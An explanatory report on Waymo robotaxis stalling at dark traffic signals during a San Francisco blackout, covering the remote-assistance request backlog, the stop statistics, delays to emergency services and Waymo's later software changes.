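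According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline that fits this explanation. Some lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

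All of this evidence comes from Waymo. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also attributes its account of the confirmation checks to Waymo's statement. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to disclose how many remote operators it had per car or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. A surge in requests is the best-supported explanation for cars waiting at dark lights, but outsiders can't check how much of the disruption it caused.

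Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reports that the outage disabled only hundreds of signals, so Waymo's figure must include repeated crossings of the same junctions. According to the filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Dividing the stops by the crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and Waymo doesn't say how many of the successful crossings involved a long wait. SFCTA appears to have confused stops with cars when it stated that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

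Waiting was an unsafe default on those streets. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Waymo's hotline for emergency workers was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Some robotaxis also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS points out that remote helpers who treat each car separately may struggle to clear such jams.

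Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out. A company director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars that have received notice of a regional outage don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals.

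This should prevent many false alarms, since the cars already had a workable rule for dark signals. But it also removes a human check during large emergencies, when a dark light may not be the only hazard. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman says regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could knock out the traffic lights and damage the road ahead, and a car that assumed an ordinary blackout would drive on without asking for help.
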